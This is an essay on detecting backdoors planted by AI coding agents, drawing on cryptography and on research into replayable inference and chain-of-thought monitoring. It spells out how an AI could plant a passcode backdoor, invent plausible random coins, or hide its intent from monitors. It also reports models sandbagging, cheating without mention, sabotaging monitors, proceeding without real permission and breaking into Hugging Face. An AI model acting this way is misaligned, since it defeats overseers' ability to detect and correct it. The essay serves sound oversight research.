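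To interpret a secret in the trace, the overseer has to know which kind of design the AI chose. With a public-coin design, an honest AI can draw every parameter in full view, so an unexplained secret behind a parameter is grounds for suspicion. With a secret-coin design, even an honest trace contains the two primes, so the overseer has to find out what the AI did with them. There is probably no general way to convert secret-coin functions into public-coin ones, since cryptographers have proved that no method can work if it treats the original function as a black box. An overseer who wants to see the coins safely therefore has to ask for a public-coin design from the start.

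Sometimes an author can generate parameters with or without learning a secret about them, and the parameters look the same either way. The best-known case is Dual EC, a pseudorandom generator that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included in a 2006 standard. It uses two fixed points, $P$ and $Q$, on an elliptic curve, which is a set of points with a rule for adding them. If someone picks both points independently at random, nobody can feasibly find the number $d$ for which adding $d$ copies of $Q$ gives $P$. But someone who picks $Q$ and $d$ first and computes $P$ from them knows $d$.

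The standard gave the two points without showing how its designers chose them. In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that anyone who knew $d$ could work out the generator's internal state from about 32 bytes of output and predict everything that followed. They couldn't tell whether anyone knew $d$. In 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the US National Security Agency had engineered the weakness, and NIST advised against using the generator and later dropped it.

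An appendix to the standard described how users could generate their own points in a way that others could check. But using different points does not by itself protect users. In 2015 Juniper, a maker of network equipment, disclosed that someone had secretly altered the code of its firewalls, which used Dual EC with Juniper's own $Q$. Researchers found that the alteration included a new value for $Q$.

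### When the AI also chooses the design

Goldwasser and colleagues limit their remedies to clients who need only the provider's computing power. They call the case where the client also needs the provider's expertise "considerably harder" and leave it for future work. Writing code belongs to the harder case. A request for a login service doesn't determine one correct program for each choice of random numbers, so the overseer has no $T(D;r)$ to compare the result with.

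The AI can therefore accept random numbers from the overseer and write the rest of the program so that they give no protection. Suppose the overseer supplies $c$ before the AI has written the part of the recovery program that checks passcodes. The AI could make the program combine the hash of the passcode with a second constant before comparing it with $c$, and choose that constant so that a passcode it knows passes the check. The program would contain the overseer's 256 bits unchanged, but the AI would still know a working passcode.

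Changing the order of steps fixes this example. The AI commits to the whole program except for $c$, and then the overseer draws $c$ at random. However the program transforms a 128-bit passcode before the comparison, it can produce at most $2^{128}$ different results, so a random $c$ is among them with probability at most $2^{-128}$. This argument covers only the comparison with $c$. The program could have another way in that doesn't involve $c$, and supplying random numbers would not close it.

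An overseer can still take over the parts of the job that have a fixed algorithm, such as filling in constants or generating a neural network's starting weights, but it can't take over the design.

### The language model as the fixed algorithm

If the AI is a language model, the model is itself a fixed algorithm that turns a prompt and some coins into text. At each step it gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score. Common sampling software then adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total:

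$$t=\arg\max_i\,(\ell_i+\tau z_i).$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the score of token $i$, $z_i$ is the noise, and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature. A pseudorandom generator produces the noise from a short seed. In principle, an overseer who chose the seed can rerun the model and check that the AI wrote exactly what its weights produce from the prompt and that seed.

This is a weaker guarantee than the one for the loan classifier. There, the honest algorithm was harmless by assumption, so restoring its distribution solved the problem. Here, the algorithm is the AI under suspicion, and if its weights lead it to write backdoors, it will also write them with supplied coins. What it loses is any random number that the overseer doesn't have. Any secret would have to come from the weights, the prompt and the supplied coins, through steps that the overseer can repeat. (Whether a model can produce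 a good secret in this way is a separate question.)

Without the random numbers, even a well-informed auditor can fail. Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in 2026 that, under cryptographic assumptions, two AI agents can hold a hidden conversation inside an ordinary one without being detected by an auditor who knows both models and their private contexts. The result depends on the auditor not having the random numbers that the agents were supposed to use. With those numbers, the auditor could recompute every message of an honest conversation and see where the agents departed from it.

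Activations cannot replace the random numbers here. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) explains why for companies that run models for customers. Some checking methods have the company submit a compressed record of the model's activations along with the text. A dishonest company could write any text, run it through the genuine model, and record activations that match perfectly. The record would show that the model had processed the text, but not that the model had generated it. Replaying the generation with the right seed directly tests how the words were chosen.

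### How exact a replay can be

In practice, two runs with the same seed often differ. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can change the total. A machine that keeps 16 significant digits computes $(10^{16}+1)-10^{16}$ as 0 but $(10^{16}-10^{16})+1$ as 1. The order in which a graphics chip adds numbers can depend on the hardware, the software and how many other requests the server is handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times, always taking the highest-scoring token, and produced 80 different texts.

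Their own method tolerates these differences. The verifier feeds the finished text through a trusted copy of the model, adds the noise from the shared seed, and measures how far each token falls short of the one the copy would have picked. More than 98% of tokens match exactly, and where they don't, there are usually only two or three candidates. The check takes fairly little computing time because a model can process a finished text several times faster than it can write it.

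The remaining 2% could still matter for backdoors. A program of 10,000 tokens might contain up to 200 places where an honest rerun gives a different token. If the verifier accepted either of two candidates at each place, someone who controlled the server could choose about 200 bits, which is more than a 128-bit key contains. Karvonen and colleagues judge batches of tokens by their combined score because a single token seldom provides enough evidence. This is a good way to catch a company that secretly runs a cheaper version of the model, because the switch affects every token. A few substitutions between nearly tied tokens would be much harder to notice.

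Exact replay removes this slack, and several recent systems achieve it under controlled conditions. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that 10,000 runs matched bit for bit across two machines with the same type of chip, on tasks that included writing code. Between two types of chip, the scores differed by about one part in ten million, so the verifier needs the same type as the operator. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server that generates tokens quickly, recomputes them in a fixed order, and releases them only if the results match. The paper notes that operators need exact repeatability only for certain tasks, such as audits.

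Recording the seed is not enough for a replay if the two copies of the software use up random numbers differently. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives an example from Ollama, a program for running language models. When its filters leave only one possible token, Ollama skips the random draw. A verifier that makes the draw anyway will be one random number ahead for the rest of the text.

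Even a perfect replay doesn't show who chose the seed. EigenAI users can vary the seed and still prove that their text matches the seed they declared. A user who tried a million seeds and kept the most convenient text would pass this check and have about 20 bits of influence over the result. To prevent this, the overseer has to supply the seed or make the operator commit to one before the operator sees the prompt.

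An overseer who doesn't control the server could ask for a cryptographic proof of the computation instead of replaying it, but producing one is still very slow for language models. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs about 44 minutes to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion parameters. They estimate that another system, used on a 13-billion-parameter model, would need roughly 23 days of preparation and 18 days of proving for a 2,000-token answer.

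If the AI's artifact is itself a neural network, the overseer will want to replay its training too. *ReplayAudit* (2026) does this for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. It exactly reproduced all 2,100 training steps it evaluated, on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The repeatable arithmetic this requires made training about 9 to 13% slower, which is much less overhead than a cryptographic proof would add. But the Random Fourier Features backdoor would survive a replay that started from the trainer's own random matrix, because the trainer tampered only with the draw of that matrix and ran every later step correctly.

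### Random numbers from outside the model

An AI coding agent also runs other programs, which can get randomness from the operating system, the clock, or the order in which parallel tasks finish. The language model's seed doesn't control any of this. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses a method from software debugging that records every input that could vary and reruns everything else. For models on shared servers, which may not give the same output twice, it records the output and measures how often a rerun leads to the same action. A single local model with a fixed seed gave exactly the same output each time.

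A transcript of everything the tools return may still miss a key. If the AI runs a program that generates a random key and returns only its hash, the transcript contains the command and the hash but not the key. The overseer therefore also needs a record of what happens inside the tools, or can instead supply their random numbers by replacing the random source in the agent's sandbox, the isolated environment in which it works, with a generator whose seed the overseer chose.

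Neither seeing the random numbers nor supplying them controls what the AI takes in from outside the sandbox. The cryptographer Matthew Green argues in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that nobody can seal useful agents off completely, because they need information from databases, tools and often the live internet. The overseer can record what a website sent but usually can't rerun the website or see how it produced its answer. If the AI copies a 256-bit constant from a web page, the overseer can't tell how it was generated, just as outsiders couldn't tell how the points of Dual EC were chosen. If someone else holds the matching key, even a perfect trace of the AI's computation will not contain it. But the record shows that the constant came from outside, so the overseer can reject it and draw a new one at random.

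## Can the AI give a false account of how it wrote the code?

An overseer can ask an AI how it wrote a program. The AI's answer is testimony, as is anything it says about the work in comments or design notes. The overseer can instead use instrumentation, which means recording the work with their own equipment, for example by logging every command the AI runs and every random number it draws. Testimony is easier to collect and usually easier to read, but an AI that has hidden a backdoor has a reason to lie.

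In March 2024, Jia Tan replaced the two test files that concealed the backdoor's code in XZ Utils, and lied about how they were made. Jia Tan wrote in the accompanying note that the old files came from random numbers on a local machine, and that the new ones used a constant seed to make them easier to reproduce. The note didn't give the seed. Anyone who had asked for it, and for the program that used it, could have tested the story.

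### What the artifact can confirm

An overseer can check some of the AI's claims about how it wrote a program against the program itself. If the AI says it compiled the program from certain source code, the overseer can compile the same code and compare the files. Designers of cryptographic algorithms often choose constants so that outsiders can check where they came from. SHA-256, for instance, uses 64 constants derived from the cube roots of the first 64 prime numbers, and anyone can recompute them.

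A successful check shows that the claimed method produces the artifact, but not that the AI used it. Sometimes this doesn't matter. Suppose the constant $c$ in the recovery program equals the first 256 binary digits after the point in the cube root of 2. However the AI arrived at $c$, it could not have chosen $c$ to be the hash of a passcode it knew. But it may have had some freedom in choosing the formula. If a million formulas would have looked equally natural, that choice gave it about 20 bits of influence, the same as choosing among a million draws from a fair source.

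If the AI says instead that it drew $c$ at random, the overseer has nothing to recompute. A fair draw could produce any 256-bit string, so no value of $c$ contradicts the claim.

### Inventing the coins

Cryptographers study a general version of this problem under the name of invertible sampling. The main negative result comes from Ishai, Kumarasubramanian and colleagues (2010), in *On Invertible Sampling and Adaptive Security*. Let $A$ be an efficient program that uses random numbers to produce an output $y$, and that may learn a secret on the way. Invertible sampling requires two more efficient programs. $B$ is an alternative to $A$ whose outputs look the same, and $B^{-1}$ takes an output and finds coins that would have made $B$ produce it. Agrikola, Couteau and colleagues (2020), in *On Pseudorandom Encodings*, state the two conditions formally. Slightly simplified, they are

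$$\{y : y\leftarrow A\}\approx\{y : y\leftarrow B\},$$

$$\{(r,y) : y\leftarrow B(r)\}\approx\{(B^{-1}(y),y) : y\leftarrow B\},$$

where $r$ stands for the coins that $B$ really used and $\approx$ means that no efficient algorithm can tell the two sides apart. Under the second condition, invented coins have to look like real ones even to someone who also has the output.

Together, the conditions let someone who ran $A$ pretend to have run $B$. They compute $B^{-1}(y)$ and present the result as their coins. If an overseer had an efficient test that exposed this false account, anyone could distinguish $A$'s outputs from $B$'s by running $B^{-1}$ on them and applying the test, which would contradict the first condition.

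The easy case in the slides of Ishai and colleagues is a pseudorandom generator that stretches $n$ bits into $2n$. Here $B$ draws $2n$ random bits and outputs them unchanged, so $B^{-1}$ only has to return the output. Someone can therefore present a random-looking string as the random bits that produced it. The dishonest author of the recovery program only has to do this with $c$. The author computes $c$ by hashing a passcode $s$, but reports it as 256 randomly drawn bits.

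Faking an account of the tampered matrix of Goldwasser and colleagues takes a little more work. One standard way to make a Gaussian number is to draw $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1, then look up the value that has a fraction $u$ of the bell curve below it. The lookup also works backwards, so an entry of 1.00 gives $u\approx0.841$ and an entry of −0.50 gives $u\approx0.309$. The dishonest trainer can therefore calculate a draw that would have produced each entry in the matrix. Since nobody can efficiently tell the matrix from an honest one, nobody can efficiently tell these invented draws from honest ones either.

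### When nobody knows an innocent route

It is much harder to give a false account of how a product of two large primes was made. The usual method picks primes $p$ and $q$ at random and multiplies them to get $N$, so the coins for this method reveal both primes. To claim it never knew them, an AI needs another method that produces such numbers without generating their factors along the way.

Picking a random number of the right size doesn't work, because a third of whole numbers are divisible by 3 and a product of two large primes never is. Drawing random numbers until one is a product of two large primes doesn't work either, because nobody knows an efficient way to recognise one. Ishai and colleagues listed an invertible sampler for these products as an open problem. So if the AI has to show how it sampled $N$, its account will contain $p$ and $q$, and the overseer will know there is a secret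 to ask about.

Ishai and colleagues also prove that some samplers have no invertible substitute, assuming that extractable one-way functions and non-interactive zero-knowledge proofs exist. As Canetti and Dakdouk explain in *Extractable Perfectly One-way Functions*, anyone who computes a value in the range of an extractable one-way function "knows" an input that produces it. Formally, for every efficient program that outputs such values, there is an efficient extractor that reads the same coins and finds the input. The existence of these functions is a strong assumption because it makes a claim about every possible way of computing the value. Non-interactive zero-knowledge proofs are written proofs that convince a reader that a statement is true and reveal nothing else.

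Let $f$ be an extractable one-way function, and let $A$ pick a random $x$ and output $y=f(x)$ with a zero-knowledge proof that $y$ is in the range of $f$. If suitable programs $B$ and $B^{-1}$ existed, someone with only $y$ and the proof could run $B^{-1}$ to get coins for $B$, then give those coins to $B$'s extractor, which would return an input that $f$ maps to $y$. This would invert $f$, which is infeasible by assumption.

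This theorem gives an overseer little protection. It shows that some samplers resist a false account, but an AI that chooses its own design can avoid them. A dishonest author would also be unlikely to use the sampler in the theorem's proof, because every output comes with a proof that a secret input exists. Someone writing the recovery program would leave that proof out, and $c$ would pass as random.

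The impossibility also depends on the setting. Agrikola and colleagues show that if everyone can use a public string generated by a trusted party, every efficient sampler has an invertible substitute, assuming indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions. The string can contain an obfuscated program that produces outputs from a secret without revealing it, so a person can run the program and truthfully say they never knew the secret. Ishai and colleagues had claimed informally that their negative result carried over to this setting, but according to Agrikola and colleagues, it does so only under a much stronger extractability assumption, which is incompatible with indistinguishability obfuscation. An AI can't create this situation alone, because someone else has to generate the string.

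### A false story that fits the evidence

Deniable encryption systems are designed to let their users lie about what they encrypted. *Bi-Deniable Public-Key Encryption* gives the example of a surprise party that Alice and Bob have planned in encrypted messages. Eve, who has parental authority, orders them to hand over their keys and any random numbers they kept. With ordinary encryption, they could not lie convincingly, because Eve can encrypt the message Alice claims to have sent, using the random numbers Alice claims to have used, and compare the result with the encrypted message she intercepted. Typically only the true message can match.

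Canetti, Dwork and colleagues (1997), in *Deniable Encryption*, asked whether Alice could hand over false coins that pass this test. In their definition, Alice encrypts $m_1$ with coins $r$ to get the ciphertext $e$. She can then run an efficient faking algorithm that takes $m_1$, $r$, $e$ and any other message $m_2$, and returns coins $r'$ that make $e$ look like an encryption of $m_2$. Bob can still read the real message because he has secret information that Eve lacks.

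Their own scheme achieves this only partly. Ciphertext length grows in proportion to $1/\delta$, where $\delta$ measures how well Eve can tell false coins from true ones. Reducing $\delta$ from one in a thousand to one in a million therefore makes every ciphertext a thousand times longer. In 2014 Amit Sahai and Brent Waters made $\delta$ negligible with ciphertexts of reasonable length, assuming that indistinguishability obfuscation exists. When Coladangelo, Goldwasser and Vazirani reviewed the field in *Deniable Encryption in a Quantum World* (2021), all fully efficient public-key schemes for ordinary computers still relied on obfuscation.

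An overseer who asks an AI for its coins after the work is done is in Eve's position. The coins may fit the artifact, and a rerun may reproduce it exactly, even if the AI produced it another way. This is also a problem for honest authors. Canetti and colleagues point out that Alice can't convince Eve even when she hands over the real message and coins, because Eve knows Alice could have opened the ciphertext in other ways.

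Coladangelo and colleagues define when an account counts as proof. The check on accounts must be complete, meaning that an honest author can produce an account that passes, and sound, meaning that nobody can feasibly produce two conflicting accounts of the same output that both pass. Rerunning the encryption with the reported random coins meets both conditions for ordinary encryption in which each ciphertext has only one possible message, but it is not sound for deniable encryption.

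The obvious check on the recovery program is also unsound. The program's dishonest author can either report $c$ as 256 random bits or reveal $s$ and show that it hashes to $c$, and both accounts will match the program. The false claim that $c$ is random requires no obfuscation, so the impracticality of the Sahai–Waters scheme doesn't prevent it.

### Recording the work

Canetti and colleagues state that deniable encryption works only if Eve can't read Alice's memory and arrives after Alice has sent the message. An overseer who runs the AI on their own machines can break the first condition by recording the computation, where $s$ would appear, or the second by setting terms before the work starts.

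The AI must not control the recording, because a log it keeps for itself is still testimony, even if it writes each line as it acts. Canetti and colleagues describe "plan-ahead" schemes, in which the sender has to choose the false message while encrypting the true one. Lying is easier to achieve under this restriction, since simple changes to their constructions give plan-ahead schemes with negligible $\delta$. An AI that expects questions could similarly prepare a false history while writing the program. Its chain of thought is also testimony, since the AI writes it, and how often it is truthful has to be measured.

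Recording also helps check claims of deletion. An AI that used $N$ might admit that it generated $p$ and $q$ but say it erased them immediately. Canetti and colleagues note that outsiders can't verify that someone has erased data. A recording of every place the AI could write to would at least show whether it copied the primes first.

### Commitments before the work

An overseer can stop the AI from inventing coins by fixing both $B$ and the coins $r$ before the work begins, because the output then has to be $B(r)$. If the coins are left open until afterward, the output $y$ is already fixed, and the AI can look for any $r$ that satisfies $B(r)=y$. Coladangelo and colleagues make the same point about encryption. Someone who dictates both the message and the coins before Alice encrypts can later check whether she obeyed, and no scheme for ordinary computers can prevent this. Their quantum scheme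 does prevent it, because its randomness comes from a measurement that even the sender can't control.

In the recovery program, the overseer has to draw $c$ after the AI has committed to the rest of the program. Having the AI commit to $c$ alone would achieve nothing, because it could commit to the hash of a passcode it already knows.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) applies a similar idea to the training of large neural networks. A developer reports a transcript of the training run, and a verifier has to decide whether it is the original or one the developer made up later to fit the final weights. The paper suggests making the developer commit to the training data and settings at the start. At that point nobody knows the final weights, so the developer can't construct a false transcript that ends at them.

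The verifier then has to check that the developer followed the transcript. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) describes retraining from one saved copy of the weights to the next and accepting the segment if the gap between the retrained weights and the saved ones is small compared with how far the weights moved. Retraining takes so much computing that a verifier can do it for only a small share of the segments, so it is likely to miss a brief deception. If one segment in 1,000 is false and the verifier reruns 50 at random, the chance of choosing the false one is 5%. The paper also offers tests that take less computing and can cover every segment.

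An AI agent writing code can't commit to all its inputs at the start, as a developer training on a fixed dataset can, because it runs a test, reads the error and then decides what to do next. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* notes the same difficulty for online reinforcement learning, where the training data is generated during training. An overseer can still save a copy of the program before the AI sees each test result, so that the AI can't rewrite its earlier drafts to fit a story it invents later.

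### What a faithful recording leaves open

Even if a recording is complete and the AI can't alter it, it shows only operations and numbers, and the overseer has to work out what they were for. Suppose the recording shows the AI drawing 128 random bits and hashing them. The AI might be planting a passcode, or writing a test to confirm that the program rejects a random passcode. In this case the overseer can follow the hash and see whether it ends up as $c$ in the finished program.

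Other cases have no such value to follow. If the AI writes "less than or equal to" where the program needed "less than", an attacker may be able to read one item past the end of a list. The recording shows exactly when the AI made that choice and reproduces every number in its network at the time. The overseer would have to understand those numbers to tell a mistake from sabotage.

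## How far can an overseer rely on the AI's written reasoning?

An AI that writes "less than or equal to" where the program needed "less than" may have explained why in its chain of thought. An overseer can search that reasoning for signs that the error was deliberate. There is usually too much text for people to read, so a second language model, the monitor, reads it and flags anything suspicious.

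The chain of thought is testimony, but unlike an explanation after the fact, it is also part of how the AI does the work. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by about 40 authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, argues for reading it alongside other safety methods. The paper warns that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed and that the opportunity to monitor AIs this way may not last.

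### Why a long computation needs text

Most current language models are Transformers. A Transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, say 100. Each layer works on the numbers the layer below produced for the current token and earlier ones. A result from layer 60 can therefore reach layer 61 at any later token, but never layer 60 or below.

At the top of its stack of layers, the model scores the possible next tokens and picks one, which then enters at the bottom. A result computed at the top can be used in further computation only through that token.

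Suppose a model has 100 layers, and each layer can do one step of a calculation. If the calculation has 10,000 steps and each step needs the result of the one before, the model has to stop about 100 times to write its intermediate result into one or more tokens before it can continue. A token from a vocabulary of 200,000 carries less than 18 bits, so a large intermediate result takes several tokens. An overseer who keeps the text has those intermediate results.

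*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without interpretable intermediate steps such as a chain of thought. The paper computes upper limits on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models and provides a program that does the same for any neural network.

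Some calculations that look long have shortcuts. Following a chain of 1,000 links one at a time takes 1,000 steps. A machine that does many things at once can first work out where every two links lead, then every four, then every eight, and reach the end in 10 rounds. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that some efficient computations have no such shortcut. An AI agent can also write and run a short program to do the long calculation, but the program and the command to run it will appear in the record of its actions.

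The argument also depends on the design of the network. A looped Transformer sends its numbers through the same layers several times before it picks a token. With four loops, the model in the example would do 400 steps per token and need to write only about 25 times. If a network could pass its results back to its first layer as raw numbers instead of tokens, it would not need to write at all.

### How much models do without writing

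This argument doesn't cover short computations, and a model needs only a short one to pick the wrong comparison sign. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) therefore calls for testing which dangerous things a model can do without its chain of thought.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models competition mathematics problems and made them answer immediately, without written reasoning. It estimated how long a problem must take a human to solve before a model fails on it half the time. The estimate was 3.6 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.9 minutes for its successor, GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). AISI cautions that the second figure may be too high because some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data. The test involved mathematics rather than code,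 but OpenAI also found that Astra can do far more kinds of task without written reasoning than earlier models could.

Ordinary progress seems to make models better at reasoning without writing it down. Developers judge a language model's basic training partly by its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models with lower perplexity reason better without writing, and that some changes of architecture also improve this ability. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning. If the link holds, developers can't improve their models in the usual way without also increasing what the models can do without writing out their reasoning.

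Press reports said that Astra is a looped Transformer. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* says looping lets the model think for longer before each token. Several safety researchers told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might loop their models much further. A developer could instead use a smaller model with a long chain of thought, which is easier to monitor. OpenAI has found that such a model can sometimes match a stronger model with a short chain of thought, Inc. Russia reports. But it uses more computing power, which is expensive for a company that handles millions of requests.

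### Necessary text can leave out the purpose

A model that has to write out some of its reasoning to finish a task may still leave out what the overseer wants to know. Suppose an AI has to work out where a block of memory ends, and the calculation is too long to do without writing it down. The calculation is the same whether the AI then stops at the last item or deliberately goes one past it, so the overseer would see every intermediate result without learning which the AI intended.

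Earlier research had suggested that chains of thought become monitorable once a task is hard enough to require them. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) found this too simple in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*. They distinguish four levels of necessity and found monitoring failures at each of the lowest three, the ones they tested, on difficult prediction tasks. This doesn't contradict the argument about layers, which shows only that some information has to pass through the text.

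Models also leave out things that influenced them in their written reasoning. In April 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). When the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints, the models often wrote false justifications instead of mentioning the hints.

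These percentages may understate how useful the written reasoning is. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed for not mentioning the hint counted as faithful under other measures.

Another difficulty is that a model given a hint might have succeeded without it. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that corrects for this. Suppose a model passes 40% of tasks without the hint and 80% with it. The hint then accounts for only half of the successes in the hinted runs, so a monitor that attributes 40% of them to the hint scores $0.4/0.5=0.8$ out of 1.

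An overseer also has to understand the written reasoning. AISI found that Astra's reasoning is more compressed than its predecessors' and contains more phrases with no clear meaning, though people can generally follow it. There are early signs that it becomes harder to read later in a long task. Overseers outside the company may have less information because they usually see only summaries of the reasoning. In AISI's tests on long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of these summaries were missing.

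Developers could train models to write clear English, but *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) leaves open whether they should. If models drift into strange language by accident, a little training pressure might keep their text readable. But the same pressure could make the text less truthful while it still looks normal, and the overseer would then lose the warning that strange language provides.

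### What the monitor catches that the code doesn't show

An overseer worried about backdoors can check whether the AI's written reasoning helps by comparing a monitor given only the AI's actions, including the code, with one also given the chain of thought. If both catch the same cases, the written reasoning doesn't improve detection.

OpenAI built a set of tests for this comparison, described in *Monitoring Monitorability* by Melody Guan and colleagues, and Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released most of the data. Some tests change the model's situation, for instance by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change affected the answer. Others ask which steps the model took to solve a problem, or whether its output has some property, such as code that cheats to pass its tests. The score is the share of positive cases that the monitor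 flags multiplied by the share of negative cases that it clears:

$$\text{score}=\Pr[\text{flag}\mid\text{positive}]\times\Pr[\text{clear}\mid\text{negative}].$$

A monitor that flags 90% of positive cases and clears 80% of negative ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

On these tests, monitors that can read the chain of thought do substantially better than monitors that see only actions and outputs, and longer chains of thought generally help. But access to the reasoning helped less with Astra than with Sol. The monitor that sees everything did worse on Astra than on Sol at most chain-of-thought lengths, while the monitor that sees only actions did better. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought.

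OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter chains of thought, some of them empty. On several tests the gap largely closes when Astra writes as much as Sol, but on others it remains. One test gives the models coding tasks that tempt them to cheat. Sol tends to describe its workaround as a way to bypass the constraint, while Astra often presents the same kind of workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code. OpenAI does not consider this proof of deliberate concealment. But Sol's wording is more useful to a monitor because it reveals an intention that would be hard to establish from the code.

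AISI's tests of Astra show that written reasoning can clarify what an AI's actions leave ambiguous. In simulated security exercises, Astra often asked for permission to do something and sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies. Judged by its actions alone, this could be an honest misunderstanding, but in some cases its chain of thought showed that it had recognised the replies as automated.

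Written reasoning has also helped in a real investigation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an independent inquiry, wrote that not having chain-of-thought transcripts would have greatly hindered it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026). But his team already knew that an attack had happened, whereas an overseer looking for a backdoor doesn't know whether one exists.

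Extra text can also make a monitor worse. AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra, a model from November 2026, check simulated records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19% of these violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's published account doesn't explain the difference or give the number of records, so the exact figures deserve caution. AISI notes that models from the same family may share blind spots.

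An overseer can run one monitor on the actions alone and a second on the full record, then investigate anything either one flags. That way, the extra text can't hide a violation that the first monitor would catch from the actions. On AISI's records, this would have missed at most 19% of the violations, though it would also raise more false alarms.

### Keeping the grader away from the reasoning

During training, a grader (a program or another model) scores the AI's work, and the AI changes in ways that raise its score. If the grader also reads the chain of thought and penalises signs of bad intent, the AI can raise its score by behaving well or by no longer writing about its intent. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when a monitor found plans to cheat in its reasoning, and the model learned to cheat without mentioning the plan.

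Google has since published figures on this effect in its safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. They come from a small training run, not part of any released model, in which the reasoning was visible during grading. Signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while words about cheating in the chain of thought fell by 61%. The share of cheating that the text did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

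The obvious remedy is to hide the reasoning from the grader, and Google's data support it. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before. Developers can still read the chain of thought and investigate what it reveals, as long as they don't let the findings affect the scores.

Developers can easily break the rule against grading chains of thought during training by accident. OpenAI discovered that it had graded some, and concluded that this probably did little damage. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* found the evidence mostly persuasive. The reviewer judged that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had.

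Even strict separation may not be enough. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that badly designed rewards can also make a model harder to monitor. It cites earlier work on another cause. The same network writes both the reasoning and the answer, so if training teaches it to keep suspicious words out of its answers, it may leave them out of its reasoning too.

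Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, train for openness directly by rewarding a chain of thought for how much information it carries about the model's own output. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model can't learn to fool one. The method improved monitorability in three models whose chains of thought they had deliberately made less informative. It may help less with a backdoor, because someone could predict every line of a program from a chain of thought that doesn't explain what one of the lines is for.

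### Models that can control what they write

In early 2026, the risk that a model would tailor its reasoning to a monitor seemed low. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, from March, introduced a test that gives models rules for their chain of thought, such as avoiding a particular word. Most models followed the rules less than 10% of the time, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. One model used a forbidden word, noted that it had done so, then used it four more times.

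Six months later, Astra followed such rules in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. The cause is not clear. In the March study, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) greatly reduced this kind of control, but in Astra it increased during such training. OpenAI is fairly confident that no grader was putting significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, and that the new architecture is not the cause.

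A model's ability to follow a rule about capital letters is only a rough guide to how well it could hide a plan. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models' scores on rule-following and monitoring tests, and found that the relationship depended on which rule and which monitoring test were used. OpenAI therefore also told Astra to hide things and measured how often its monitors noticed. These tests show what the model can do when asked, which is different from what it would do on its own.

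In one test, Astra did ordinary coding work on OpenAI's software while secretly carrying out sabotage, such as disabling a monitoring system. It was much better than Sol at getting the sabotage past a monitor that read only the chain of thought, but it almost never got past a sensitive monitor that also saw the actions. This is good news about sabotage in general but weaker evidence about backdoors, because disabling a monitoring system is visible in the commands, while a good backdoor looks harmless in the code.

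In a test closer to the case of a deliberate bug, OpenAI asked Astra to perform below its ability on 50 programming tasks and to avoid detection. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught none of this. The first stage of OpenAI's regular monitoring system, which also saw the actions, caught 2.1%. It caught less than half even when nobody had told Astra to hide what it was doing. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that secretly underperformed. A deliberate bug poses the same problem for an overseer, because an honest programmer could have written the identical line.

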